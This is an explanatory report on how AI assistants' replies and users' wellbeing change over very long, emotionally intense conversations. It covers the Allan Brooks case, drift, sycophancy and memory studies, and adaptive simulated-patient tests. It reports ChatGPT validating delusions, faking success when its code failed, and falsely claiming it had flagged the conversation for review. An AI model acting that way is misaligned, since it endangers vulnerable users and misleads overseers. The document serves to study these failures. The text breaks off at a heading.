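# How assistant behaviour and user wellbeing change across very long, emotionally intense conversations

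## What a very long, emotionally intense session is and how risk can grow with its length

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer messages in ordinary language. Each uses a large language model, a system that has learned patterns from an enormous body of text and writes replies by predicting one piece of text at a time. Most people use assistants for short tasks, such as finding a recipe or drafting an email. Some also bring them grief, panic, suicidal thoughts or a theory they believe will change the world, and a few of those people continue for hours or hundreds of messages in one session.

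Since 2025, doctors, reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers have described very long, emotionally intense conversations that ended in delusion, hospitalization or death. Late in such a conversation, both the assistant's replies and the person's condition can look much worse than they did at the start. This does not necessarily mean that length caused the harm, because a long conversation gives a model more chances to give a bad reply, and people who are already unwell may be more likely to continue.

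### Turns, threads, sessions and context

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. A thread is one conversation in the app, which a user starts by pressing "new chat". A session is a stretch of use without a long break. One session can include several threads, as when someone opens five new chats in one sleepless night, and one thread can span about thirty sessions if someone returns to it every evening for a month. The context is the text a model takes as input before it writes its next reply. It includes the earlier conversation in the thread and, in products with a memory feature, can include material from older threads.

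A vulnerable user is a person whose present state or history makes a poor reply more harmful. Examples include people with suicidal thoughts, isolation, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy and mood, usually with little sleep and often with grandiose ideas). A person can become vulnerable during the conversation itself. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, described a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and moved on to personal matters. Within eight weeks he was severely manic and believed that he had found a way to predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. He entered a psychiatric ward, recovered after discharge, and seven months later had a full-time job and no symptoms. One case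 cannot prove that the chatbot caused the episode, but asking this man about past diagnoses would not have identified him as vulnerable.

The text of a chat doesn't reliably show what state a person is in. In the viewpoint *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues (2026) pointed out that two users in very different states can use similar language, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

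There is no agreed threshold for a "very long" session, partly because message count and pace can rank the same cases differently. Wong, in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, cited a lawsuit in which ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours, an average of one every two minutes. Morrin's viewpoint includes the case of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of conversation and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The boy's case involved more than twice as many messages, but at a far slower pace, so a limit on daily use that would have stopped the first user within hours might never have affected him.

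A session's length can be measured in turns, words, hours or days, and each matters for a different reason. Each turn is another chance for the model to reply badly, and the words fill its context. The hours spent talking take time from sleep, meals and work. Over days, a belief has time to harden and to reach the user's employer or family.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT, May 2025

One long episode is unusually well documented because Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, sent his entire chat history to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times*. Their August 2025 report, syndicated by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, covers 21 days, some 300 hours and more than 5,000 exchanges. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, over nine-tenths of the text. The conversation averaged over 14 hours a day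 and about 17 exchanges an hour, with roughly 18 words from Brooks and 200 from ChatGPT in each exchange.

Brooks was 47, divorced, with three sons and no history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for recipes, advice and some venting about his divorce. On 6 May, after his eight-year-old showed him a video about the digits of pi, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms, which it did correctly. The conversation drifted to number theory and physics, and when Brooks remarked that current methods seemed a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the reporters, identified this as the point where the replies went from plain and accurate to sycophantic, telling Brooks what he wanted to hear instead of what was true or useful.

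At midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It answered, "Not even remotely crazy." The next three weeks may have added to the problem, but this first failure happened within one evening.

Over the following days, ChatGPT named his theory "chronoarithmics" and described it as revolutionary. Brooks named ChatGPT "Lawrence", reached the limits of the free version and bought a $20 subscription. He wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs to test the theory on encryption. When the real programs made little progress, ChatGPT faked success and reported that the theory had cracked the encryption that protects global payments. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the material for the reporters and found that it blurred the technical and everyday meanings of terms.

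The broken code seemed to put the world in danger, so the conversation turned to preventing a disaster. ChatGPT drafted warnings, which Brooks sent to the US National Security Agency and other bodies. One mathematician at an American agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that everyone else was silent because the findings were so serious, and that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable". Brooks skipped meals, slept little and smoked more cannabis.

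Brooks later sued OpenAI, and his lawyers included dated extracts from the chat in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). The complaint is one side's account, but the extracts are still revealing. Just before three in the morning on 13 May, ChatGPT assured Brooks that it was not role-playing and that he was not hallucinating. On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was in some sort of mania. ChatGPT acknowledged that he had been "barely sleeping", which was a warning sign, but still told him that he was neither manic nor delusional.

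Brooks had doubts all along and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, about once in every hundred exchanges. ChatGPT reassured him each time. A different assistant, Google's Gemini, ended his belief in the discoveries. He used Gemini at work, and when he described the discoveries to it, it put the chance that they were real at close to zero. He took this back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long argument.

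Clinicians disagreed about what had happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety, then went through the whole transcript. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) begins with the aftermath, when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had raised critical flags and that people would review the conversation. This was false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. Brooks also wrote to the company's support staff, who answered his report of psychological harm with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT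 called him.

Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers, programs that label each message, which OpenAI had built with MIT researchers and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Those shares are high, but agreement is not always harmful, and we can't tell from an average over the whole conversation whether agreement grew over time or was high from the start.

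When Nolan (2025) asked OpenAI about Adler's findings for *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, a spokesperson said that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its replies to people in distress. Brooks's lawsuit, one of several, followed in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and was reviewing the filings. Brooks's suit joined a coordinated proceeding in California on 3 February 2026, according to his lawyers' case page, Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

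### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

On 26 August 2025, between the newspaper report and Adler's analysis, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, an account of how ChatGPT should treat people in crisis and where it fell short. In the best-known admission on this subject by any developer, the company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

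Microsoft had drawn a similar lesson in 2023, when it temporarily capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot. OpenAI's statement is still useful evidence because the company had hundreds of millions of users and could observe its own systems in ways outsiders couldn't. But the statement is vague. OpenAI gave no failure rate and no length at which trouble begins, and it qualified the claim with "sometimes" and "may".

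The hotline example is also weaker evidence of degradation than it looks. A model that degrades would give a right answer early and a wrong one much later, but so would a model with a small, constant error rate if someone talked to it for long enough. OpenAI asserted that degradation was the cause and may have had data for it, but the example fits both explanations.

OpenAI was working on a related problem well into 2026. In a later update on how ChatGPT recognises context in sensitive conversations, it called risk that "only becomes clear over time" a difficult, long-term challenge and said the signals can be subtle or spread over many messages.

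### Four reasons why long conversations may go wrong more often

If a study of thousands of conversations finds more harm in the long ones, any of drift, accumulated exposure, selection, or a loop between user and model could explain it. The remedy depends on the cause. For instance, opening a fresh thread might undo drift but would not reduce accumulated exposure.

Drift is a change in how a model answers the same kind of message, caused by what came earlier in the conversation. The model itself stays the same, but the text it reads before each reply changes. Toner describes chatbots as "improv machines". The model builds on the scene so far, and three days into a story about world-changing mathematics, advice to get some sleep no longer fits that scene.

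To detect drift, a tester keeps the message the same and changes the conversation before it. For example, the tester sends a sentence about not having slept as an opening message, after 50 turns, and after 200. If the replies get worse, the earlier text is the cause, because nothing else has changed.

Hill and Freedman gave stretches of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT to two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each for the next reply. Both answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they came in. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Yet Gemini had dismissed the whole story when Brooks presented it in the first message of a new conversation.

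The contrast suggests that the earlier text caused the difference, but the comparison is not clean, because Brooks asked Gemini with a sceptical summary in new words and may have used a different version of the model. A stricter test would have sent his message about not eating to Gemini 2.5 Flash twice, once with the preceding conversation and once without it. The reporters also supplied fewer than 20 messages each time. If that was enough to make two other models go along with the conversation, its recent content may matter more than its length, and this kind of drift could start early.

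Starting a new chat does not always remove the earlier text. ChatGPT became able to draw on past chats in the months before Brooks's episode, and Toner warned that this makes a new chat "actually not fresh".

Accumulated exposure is the rise in the chance of at least one bad reply as a conversation gets longer, even if each reply is as safe as the first. If each reply independently has a probability p of being bad, the chance that all n replies are good is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is about 10% after 10 replies, 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

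| Chance that any one reply is bad | After 10 replies | After 100 | After 300 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 39% |

Brooks's conversation belongs in the last column. To keep the chance of even one bad reply below 5%, a model would have to fail less than about once in 5,800 replies for a 300-reply conversation, and less than about once in 97,000 for a 5,000-reply one.

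Dividing the replies into separate sessions does not change the result. Three hundred replies in one night give the same 95% as thirty chats of ten replies each. A limit on session length therefore reduces accumulated exposure only if the person talks less overall.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Suppose the model never gives a bad reply in nine out of ten conversations, but every tenth reply is bad in the rest. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance that a conversation contains a bad reply after 100 replies is 10%, not 63%, and it does not rise as the conversation continues. Taking p from a developer's published test results can also mislead. OpenAI warned, in an addendum to the technical report on its GPT-5 model, that it had built its mental health tests around hard cases and that their error rates do not represent average use.

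If risk grew only because longer conversations contain more replies, the failure rate per reply would stay constant and bad replies would fall at random points. The share of conversations with at least one bad reply would still rise with length, as the table shows, so that rise is not evidence of drift. If the rate climbed steadily from 1% to 3% over 100 replies, the share would reach 87%, compared with 63% at a constant 1%, but nobody could tell this by eye from the effect of a slightly higher constant rate.

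The bad replies in Brooks's transcript were too frequent to look like rare accidents. A constant 1% failure rate would have produced about 50 over 5,000 exchanges, but Adler's classifiers flagged most of ChatGPT's messages. The failed reality checks are even harder to explain by chance. If each of the 50 had an independent 50% chance of getting an honest answer, all of them would fail about once in a thousand trillion tries. Something linked those answers, possibly the earlier conversation or a model that was highly sycophantic from the start. OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering update only weeks before.

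People in a worse state may talk longer because they cannot sleep, have nobody else to talk to, or are manic. If so, this selection effect would make long conversations contain more harm even if their length caused none of it.

Selection can easily look like drift, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose nine in ten users are well and stop after 20 turns, while the tenth is in crisis and continues for 200. The model fails on 0.1% of replies to the first group and 1% of replies to the second, and these rates stay constant throughout the conversation. The overall failure rate is then 0.19% for the first 20 turns and 1% afterwards, because only the people in crisis remain. The rate appears to rise fivefold although no user's risk has changed. The survey data that Morrin's viewpoint cites have a similar problem, since they link heavier chatbot use to worse mental health but can't alone show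 which came first.

Researchers can check for selection by looking at the opening turns. If people who go on to have long conversations already write differently in their first ten messages, or already receive worse replies, selection is playing a part. Following the same person through short and long sessions would help, but it wouldn't remove selection entirely because people have longer sessions on worse days. The cleanest method is to assign session length at random, so that people in long and short sessions are alike at the start and selection can't explain any later difference.

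Brooks's case cannot settle the point. He had no psychiatric history and had used ChatGPT without trouble for a couple of years, which counts against the idea that he was already unwell when the conversation began. Vasan and Brooks's therapist would presumably disagree about whether a manic episode was already under way that May.

Most writers on these cases favour a feedback loop as the explanation. The user's message shapes the reply, the reply shifts the user's belief or mood, and the next message starts from there. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes researchers' account of the pattern, in which a person offers a grandiose or paranoid idea, the model affirms and elaborates it, and the exchange escalates without the pushback that a friend or therapist would give. Dohnány and colleagues, in *Nature Mental Health*, traced the process to a match between chatbots' habits and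 ordinary biases in human thinking, and ran computer simulations in which each side's belief amplified the other's. The simulations show that the mechanism can work as described, but they cannot show how often it does so in real people.

In Brooks's case the loop also extended outside the chat. ChatGPT's praise led him to write to government agencies, and when he brought their silence back to the chat, ChatGPT explained it with a story about surveillance. By then his messages differed in kind from the question about pi, and a model that answered every message exactly as it would have on the first day might still have produced worse replies because it was receiving worse messages. Such a loop differs from drift, which is a change in the model's answer to the same message, because the user's messages change too and part of the damage happens within the user.

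For that reason, a test that fixes the user's lines in advance can reveal drift but will miss the loop. To find a loop, someone has to change one side and watch the other. If the model gives a sober reply at turn 30 instead of a flattering one, and the person's certainty falls and stays lower over the next 20 turns, then the model's replies were influencing the person. The other half of the test, changing the user's message and looking at the model's reply, is easy to automate. Measuring the effect on the person is harder. Morrin's viewpoint proposes asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and then finding out how they slept that night.

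## Why a model's replies change as a conversation grows

A model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same throughout a conversation, so any drift in its replies must come from the text in its context. That text usually starts with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), followed by the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The model writes each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text so far, including what it has just written. If a conversation exceeds the model's maximum context length, the product has to drop or summarise older messages. Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, at more than a million words, would be too long for most models to process at once.

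Researchers only partly understand how earlier text changes a model's next reply. Experiments show fairly clearly that models continue patterns from their own earlier replies. Researchers have also seen models follow the system prompt less closely as other text accumulates, but the usual explanation for this is still a hypothesis.

### How a model's own replies shape the next one

Most text is consistent. A character who has praised a theory for ten pages will usually praise it on the eleventh, and a model trained to predict text will tend to continue in the same way. This explanation is plausible but unproven, although the effect can be measured.

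In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for errors and habits carried over from earlier replies in 150 real conversations, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write the replies. They found them in 104 of 729 replies (14%). For instance, a model might reuse a setting from old code after the user had asked for a different method, causing a bug. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, left the user's messages alone and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The problem disappeared in all 96 of the faulty replies they retested. Length can't explain this, because the replacement text was just as long. Some of the problems might have disappeared on any second attempt, though, so replacing the earlier replies probably fixed fewer than 96.

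A larger experiment found a much smaller effect. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller subset, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the original length, so the gain came from removing the content of the old replies rather than from shortening them. They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of these conversations, but most replacements changed nothing.

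Answering early may make a model's replies worse because people rarely give all the relevant facts at once. Laban and colleagues found that performance fell by 39% when the details of a task arrived over several turns. According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), they attributed the drop to models attempting an answer too soon. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, saw a similar loss on medical questions across 17 models. Training can largely correct this weakness. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to reach 92–100% of their single-message performance when the information came in pieces.

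A model's earlier mistakes in a conversation can also make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found this effect, which they called self-conditioning, when they gave models a long series of very simple steps (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025). Hiding all but the most recent turns reduced the effect. A "thinking" mode, in which the model works through the problem before answering, removed it altogether, according to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026).

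That result may not carry over to an emotional conversation. A model that reasons before answering can recalculate a sum from scratch, but if a user asks whether they sound delusional, its reasoning starts from the same flattering transcript. When reporters replayed Brooks's chat to two other models, both kept up ChatGPT's enthusiasm, which is consistent with self-conditioning. But the replays included Brooks's excited messages as well as ChatGPT's replies, so we can't tell which influenced the models more.

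### Why the opening instructions may lose influence

To predict each token, a model weighs the earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Each earlier token gets a score s for its relevance to the current prediction, and its share of the attention is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all the tokens. The shares add up to one, so any attention new text gets is taken from old text. Suppose the system prompt contributes 100 units to that sum and the rest of the conversation contributes another 100, so each has half the attention. If the rest of the conversation grows to 900 units, the system prompt's share falls to a tenth. But text with low scores adds very little to the sum, so a long conversation doesn't necessarily take much attention away from the system prompt.

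*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots keep following their instructions as a conversation grows. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French. In each of eight rounds, the researchers asked one copy a fixed question in place of the other's message, and used a program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction. Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions less and less, and began to follow the other copy's. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, attention to the system prompt, which contains the instructions, dropped with each new turn.

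The researchers claimed only to have shown that the two declines happen together. Artificially boosting attention to the system prompt helped the model follow it, which is some evidence of a causal link. But the models tested are old, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still describes the link as a hypothesis. Fading attention to the system prompt also can't explain every safety failure, because a model learns much of its caution about suicide or delusions in training, and that caution doesn't depend on attention to an opening instruction.

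Researchers disagree about whether length alone makes models worse. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of input, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers hid the filler from the model's attention, leaving only the distance between the problem and the question.

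Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objected that hiding the filler creates a gap in the text unlike anything a model encounters in training. Liu asked small models to find a code number in a long text. Up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text barely reduced one model's accuracy. When Liu filled the same space with similar statements, some giving a conflicting value for the same code, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. But on multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of blank padding cut the same model's accuracy from 59% to 36%. Length can therefore hurt reasoning even if it barely affects simple look-ups.

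Newer and larger models handle long inputs better, within limits. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) includes tests of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Leading models did well on some tasks, but scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder.

Long emotional conversations contain many competing statements. Someone might mention that they have stopped taking their medication, then send 80 messages about how wonderful they feel. If Liu's result extends to such text, those later messages could cause the model to overlook the statement about medication, whereas 80 messages about recipes might not.

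### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, ICML 2026) is the most detailed attempt to look inside a model during such conversations. Developers train a model to play one character, a helpful assistant, but it can play many others. The researchers wanted to know whether a model slips out of the assistant character as a conversation goes on, and whether they could see this in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

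The researchers used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open-weight models whose parameters anyone can download. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and oracle, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They also recorded each model's answers as the ordinary assistant. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model played it convincingly. The assistant axis is the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the roles. It is a direction in the space of activations, so the researchers could measure how far along it any reply lay.

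The axis seems to reflect a real feature of the models. When the researchers looked for the main way the roles differed, without labelling which one was the assistant, they found nearly the same direction in all three models. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end also made it more likely to take on another identity. Qwen, for example, began to invent a birthplace and years of work experience.

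The researchers then had three other models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. In coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved steadily away from it, whichever model played the user.

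Four kinds of user message tended to come before replies far from the assistant end:

- emotional disclosures, such as a user describing how badly their hands shook in a pottery class
- pressure on the model to reflect on its own nature
- demands that it describe what its experience feels like
- requests to write in a particular personal voice

Practical questions, technical explanations, editing and clearly defined tasks kept the models near the assistant end.

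The content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues concluded that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. The model may therefore have moved away from the assistant character because the simulated users disclosed more as they went on, rather than because long conversations gradually weaken that character. The same disclosure in a new chat might have moved the model almost as far. The researchers did not test this by sending identical messages early and late in a conversation.

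In a separate test, models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when they started further from the assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance is not harmful in itself, and the role also mattered. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant end.

#### What capping changed

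The researchers also tried to limit how far the models moved along the axis, using a method called activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the axis and raises the activations to that minimum only when they fall below it. The formula is h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0), where h is the activations, v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 10 and the position falls to 7, the formula adds back 3.

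Capping reduced the share of harmful answers by nearly 60% on a set of prompts designed to draw them out. Anthropic describes the reduction as roughly half in its own summary. Scores on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence barely changed.

The researchers then reran three emotionally charged conversations with capping, using the same user messages. In the first, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and said their family was worried. The uncapped Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped version hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In the second, a traumatised user withdrew from everyone else. The uncapped Qwen promised to be with them forever and missed a possible reference to suicide, while the capped version was still supportive but suggested contact with other people. In the third, the uncapped Llama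 endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, and the capped version recognised serious distress.

These reruns show that changing the activations can change the reply even when the user's messages stay the same. We can't tell from them how often capping would work, because there were only three conversations and the researchers had also used their case studies to check the cap's settings. The simulated users also couldn't react to the better replies, so we don't know whether their beliefs or mood would have changed.

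All three models were mid-sized, and none was a leading model or used the step-by-step reasoning now common in assistants. The method requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial products. For leading models, the closest evidence comes from tests of their replies, such as Anthropic's replays of real conversations.

#### The same question after a long coding session

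In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a larger group of models and kept the question the same. They copied real coding sessions at various points and inserted an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that would say it had no preferences in a fresh chat might choose Python mid-session and explain why. Real sessions made 17 of 23 models noticeably less assistant-like than meaningless filler of the same length did.

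The shift was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily after that. One short reminder exchange restored the model's usual manner, although control tests suggested that the interruption may have mattered more than the reminder's content.

This may be compatible with the finding that coding keeps models near the assistant end, because Lu and colleagues measured activations during coding replies, over at most 15 turns, while Ding and colleagues asked personal questions in the middle of sessions that could run past a thousand turns. A stated preference for Python is harmless, and the result is useful mainly because it shows that drift in the strict sense, a different answer to the same question, can begin early.

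### Shifting opinions, memory and sycophancy

A model's stated opinions can change within a few turns. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25%. Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to good arguments.

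In a one-sided version of the experiment with varying numbers of rounds, the models' stated opinions shifted early and then levelled off, but their choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew. A test that only asks a model for its opinion could miss this later change.

Sycophancy also seems more common in longer exchanges. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave sycophantic answers to medical questions in about 2–3% of single-turn trials and 6–9% of multi-turn ones. Part of the rise may come from accumulated exposure.

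Information about the user can have a larger effect than the length of the conversation. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person was in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

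| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

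In three of the five models, a short user profile increased sycophancy far more than tens of thousands of tokens of conversation did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that other memory systems also made models more sycophantic than the plain chat history did. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the chat.

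A new chat may therefore remove the old transcript but keep a shorter and possibly more flattering version of it. GPT 5.1's result suggests that developers can avoid this problem, although the students' chats were mostly about coursework and everyday matters. The problem might be harder to avoid when a profile includes a claim that the user has made a historic discovery.

### Why warmth and disagreement can pull apart

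People in distress need some warmth, and models tend to supply more of it as a conversation goes on. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), 16 of 17 models, all except GPT-5.5, scored higher for empathy late in a conversation than early on. But warmth can make models less honest. The main finding of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) is in its title, and the warmer models were also more sycophantic. The researchers made the training examples by rewriting answers in a warmer style, with instructions to leave every fact unchanged, so the examples were not meant to teach the models anything false.

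One likely reason is that warmth and agreement often go together in human writing. People comfort friends by taking their side, so a model that learns to sound like a friend may also learn to agree with the user. Training on human ratings can add to this, because people often prefer answers that support them. A plain contradiction can also sound colder as the user confides more.

Still, a reply can be both kind and honest. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone whose friends have humiliated them for believing that the earth is flat. A good reply says clearly that the earth is round and takes the humiliation seriously. Many tests of sycophancy would penalise the sympathy as well as any false agreement, so the researchers scored the two separately. Each conversation they scored had five user messages and five replies.

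None of the eight tested models was reliably both accurate and warm. They gave in under pressure, and became cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have counted the colder replies as an improvement. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary use.

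## What tests with simulated users have found

Researchers can't ethically leave a suicidal person alone with a chatbot to test its replies, so most of them have another language model play the person. This simulated user works from a written profile of, say, a 24-year-old barista who feels urges to harm herself when her relationships are strained. It starts a conversation with the model under test, which continues for a set number of turns or until some other stopping point. A judge model grades the replies against written criteria. Some teams use a fixed script instead of a simulated user, or have people grade the replies.

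Simulated users make it practical to run thousands of conversations and to test every model with the same users. But the simulated user's problems almost always get worse as the conversation goes on, moving from stress at work to suicidal thoughts, for instance. A message at turn 15 is therefore harder to answer well than one at turn 2, and it also has more text before it. If the replies get worse, either could be the reason.

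### How soon models cross a line

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured time to breach, the number of turns before a model first crosses a preset limit. The study tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, all since superseded, with 50 patient profiles and up to 20 turns per conversation. A model crossed a limit if it promised that the patient would be fine, took on the role of a therapist or case manager, presented itself as the patient's main support, confirmed a harmful belief, condoned self-harm or gave direct medical advice.

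Each profile ran in two versions. In the fixed version, the simulated patient followed a planned escalation whatever the model wrote. In the adaptive version, a planner checked each reply for signs that the model was softening and told the patient where to push next.

| Model | Conversations breached, fixed path | Mean turn of breach, fixed path | Mean turn of breach, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
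| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

The adaptive patient led to a breach in 88% of conversations, almost the same share as the fixed path, but in half as many turns. About half of all breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling someone they would definitely be fine. These promises are less alarming than condoning self-harm, which was rarer, but they can still do harm because repeated reassurance briefly relieves panic or obsessive fears and then makes uncertainty harder to bear.

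The mean of 9.21 turns covers only the conversations that ended in a breach. Counting each conversation without a breach as 20 turns, the minimum possible, would raise the mean to 10.6. Leaving these conversations out also distorts the ranking of the models. Grok 3 has the earliest mean breach on the fixed path, yet it breached in the fewest conversations. With the unbreached conversations included, it ties with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 11.2 turns, and DeepSeek-Chat is the weakest at 9.4.

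Every conversation stopped at its first breach, so the tests don't show what the model would have done next. A model that made one rash promise and would have corrected it a turn later got the same result as one that would have gone on to endorse a delusion. Stopping there also makes it hard to tell whether the model became more likely to fail as the conversation went on or just had more chances to fail. A constant risk of about 10% per reply would lead to a breach in 87% of conversations within 20 turns, with the average breach at turn 7.3. The actual breaches came about two turns later, so the risk probably rose during the conversation. But the profiles called for a slow start (the barista was to spend six turns on café rushes and roommate drama), which alone could explain the delay.

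GPT-5.2 wrote the patient profiles, including the definition of a breach for each patient, and then played the patient, planned the pressure and judged the replies. A single program did both the planning and the judging, so it had the exact criteria for failure when it chose each line of attack. Real users don't have that information, so the adaptive figure of 4.64 turns is probably too short for most of them. No other model checked GPT-5.2's judgements, so there may also be a blind spot shared across its roles. Cheng and colleagues read conversations from 20 of the profiles to confirm that the recorded breaches met the criteria, which could catch false alarms but not breaches that the judge had missed.

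### Scoring every turn

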